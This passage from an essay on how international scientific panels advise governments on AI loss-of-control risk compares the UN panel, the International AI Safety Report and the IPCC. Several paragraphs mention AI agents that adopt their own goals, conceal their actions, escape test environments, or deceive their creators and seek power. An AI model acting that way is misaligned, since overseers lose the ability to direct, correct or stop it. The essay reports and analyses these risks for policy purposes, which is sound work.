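In Beijing, the scientists proposed red lines that would prohibit AI systems able to copy or improve themselves autonomously, seek power or deceive their creators. In Venice, they added that developers should have to show national authorities that their systems would not cross such lines, according to Noema's *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*. The meetings show that some scientists on both sides of the rivalry between China and the West are concerned about extreme risk. But the meetings are weak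 evidence of what scientists in general think, because people who dismiss extreme risks have little reason to attend.

The UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has the strongest political mandate. In February 2026, the General Assembly voted 117 to 2 to appoint its 40 members, who were chosen from more than 2,600 candidates. The United States and Paraguay voted against (Digital Watch's *UN General Assembly appoints experts*). Bengio co-chairs the panel with Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Its first report, in July, covered seven areas, including the economy, human rights and child safety, so loss of control was only part of its work.

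The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI published *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), a brief on the Hugging Face attack, two months after OpenAI announced the attack. The brief's "default interpretation" is that people overlooked basic cybersecurity, which is LeCun's explanation. The panel was more concerned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and conceal what they do. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not treat the uncertainty as evidence that AI would remain controllable. An official could learn from the brief both explanations and which one worried the panel more.

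The panel also defined loss of control more broadly, as a situation in which people cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous AI system. In February, Bengio and colleagues had reserved the term for cases where regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. The Hugging Face attack might meet the panel's definition, but it does not meet the stricter one, because people stopped it. A minister who compared the two documents could easily mistake this change in definition for new evidence.

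| | Members | Output | Standing at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| International AI Safety Report | Over 100 experts, including government nominees | Regular review of the evidence, without policy recommendations | Broad government backing, but not from the United States |
| UN panel | 40 people appointed by the General Assembly | Annual reports and short briefs | UN mandate, with members in office until February 2029; the United States voted against it |
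| Singapore Consensus | Researchers | Research priorities | Voluntary; latest edition July 2026 |
| International Dialogues | Senior scientists, mainly Western and Chinese | Joint statements with policy demands | No power over governments; latest listed meeting July 2025 |

### What AI can borrow from climate science

The Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* describes how all scientific bodies that advise governments need those governments' trust but lose credibility if governments influence the science. The history of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which has advised governments since 1988, illustrates this problem.

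In IPCC reports, "likely" means a probability of at least 66%, and "very likely" means at least 90%. According to the 2025 AI report, some experts consider loss of control a "modest-likelihood risk", a phrase that one minister could read as 1% and another as 20%.

Probabilities would be harder to justify for AI, because nobody has data on loss of control comparable to climate scientists' long temperature records. But the IPCC also rates findings without using probabilities, grading the evidence as limited, medium or robust and, separately, the agreement as low, medium or high.

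This second scale would help officials distinguish expert conflict from shared uncertainty. In the earlier example, the dam whose engineers were both unsure would be rated "limited evidence, high agreement", and the dam whose engineers contradicted each other would be rated "low agreement". For loss of control, a minister would learn more from "limited evidence, low agreement" than from "uncertain likelihood".

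The IPCC's approval process would be riskier to copy. Governments approve its summaries for policymakers line by line, although the scientists can refuse wording that contradicts their chapters. Governments find it harder to dismiss a sentence they have approved, but they can also bargain over what goes in. In 2014, they removed charts that grouped countries' emissions by income. With the same power over the AI report, a government could have tried to remove the passage on extinction. The AI report's writers avoid this bargaining, but a government that dislikes the result can withhold its support, as the United States did.

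AI also changes too fast for the IPCC's timetable. The IPCC's last full cycle ran from 2015 to 2023, and even a yearly report can be out of date on publication. Writing on the first full AI report ended on 5 December 2024. Before it came out in January, OpenAI announced results from a model called o3, including a breakthrough on a reasoning test that Bengio had thought was out of reach. He added a note asking readers to keep this in mind when reading the risk assessments. Short briefs can keep up better, but they leave less time for checking, and the UN panel released an unedited version of its brief on Hugging Face.

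### A chair with a side, missing sceptics and cautious wording

Bengio signed the call to prohibit superintelligence. Two days after the UN panel published its brief, he told the Security Council that it faced "an unprecedented threat" and that AI companies had "no convincing technical solutions". Readers could reasonably wonder whether he influences how the reports describe the dispute. The interim edition's conclusion even appealed to the precautionary principle, which is closer to advice than to a summary of evidence.

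In Bengio's defence, he shares control of the text with the other writers, and the 2026 edition, which saw no immediate risk of loss of control, was less alarming than his speeches. Anyone eminent enough to chair such a report probably has a public position too. A co-chair who disagreed with him would be a better safeguard than a neutral chair, but Ressa also considers the risks too high, according to Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026). Because Bengio helps lead both bodies, officials should not treat their reports as two independent opinions.

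Of the six scientists who took sides on SB 1047, the three supporters all worked on the 2026 edition, Bengio as chair and Hinton and Russell as senior advisers. The three opponents, LeCun, Ng and Li, are not on the list of contributors. The list does not show whether Bengio's team invited them.

Milder sceptics took part. Sayash Kapoor was in the writing group, and the senior advisers included Arvind Narayanan and Thomas Dietterich, who criticised the 2023 survey's questions. They could make sure the report described the sceptical case fairly, but none of them is as dismissive of the danger as LeCun. Bengio could bring back the page of differing views and offer LeCun and Ng space on it, whether or not they wanted to work on the rest of the report.

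The UN panel's independence is also in dispute. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel's Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed. Such ties should be public, but they do not show which way the panel might be biased, since a donor may fund both an AI company and research into its dangers.

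Another criticism is that wording acceptable to 40 experts can hide who is responsible. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, objected that the panel's July report defined AI without mentioning the people who develop and train it. The report did identify design and deployment decisions elsewhere as the main causes of harm. The September brief partly addresses his objection by blaming neglected security and current training methods, both of which are developers' choices.

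### Whether any government changed course

The clearest sign of influence is in California, where a report by Governor Newsom's advisers borrowed the international report's risk categories and then helped shape SB 53. However, Rishi Bommasani helped write both reports, so he may have brought the same ideas to each. Newsom had also promised "workable guardrails" before the first full international report came out.

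Elsewhere, the signs of influence are weaker. Britain commissioned the international report but still had no general AI law in autumn 2026. The G7 governments have scaled back their language on safety and now emphasise prosperity, according to Lawfare. The UN panel wrote its July report for the first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, held in Geneva that month. Brookings found that in the consultations beforehand, only governments ranked building countries' AI capacity first, while most other groups put safety first. The reports may still have had an effect, since these governments might have done even less without them.

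Climate policy offers an example of a joint scientific report influencing a government. In October 2018, the IPCC published a report on limiting warming to 1.5°C. Within days, the British government asked its climate advisers whether to change its emissions target. In May 2019, they recommended net zero by 2050, relying partly on the IPCC's findings, and the target became law that June. Public documents record the steps from the report to the law.

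An AI report would pass the same test if a government cited a specific finding and then did something it had not already planned, whether that meant tightening a rule or relaxing one. The UN panel's next annual report will inform a second Global Dialogue in New York in May 2027. If the report found that agents had stopped escaping from well-built test environments, and a government responded by reducing developers' reporting duties, the panel would have influenced policy in the direction LeCun favours.

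The panel could also have a smaller success before any government acts if it persuaded LeCun and Hinton to sign a joint description of their disagreement, including the evidence that would change each man's mind. Ministers would still have to decide what to do, but they would know which evidence to look for.
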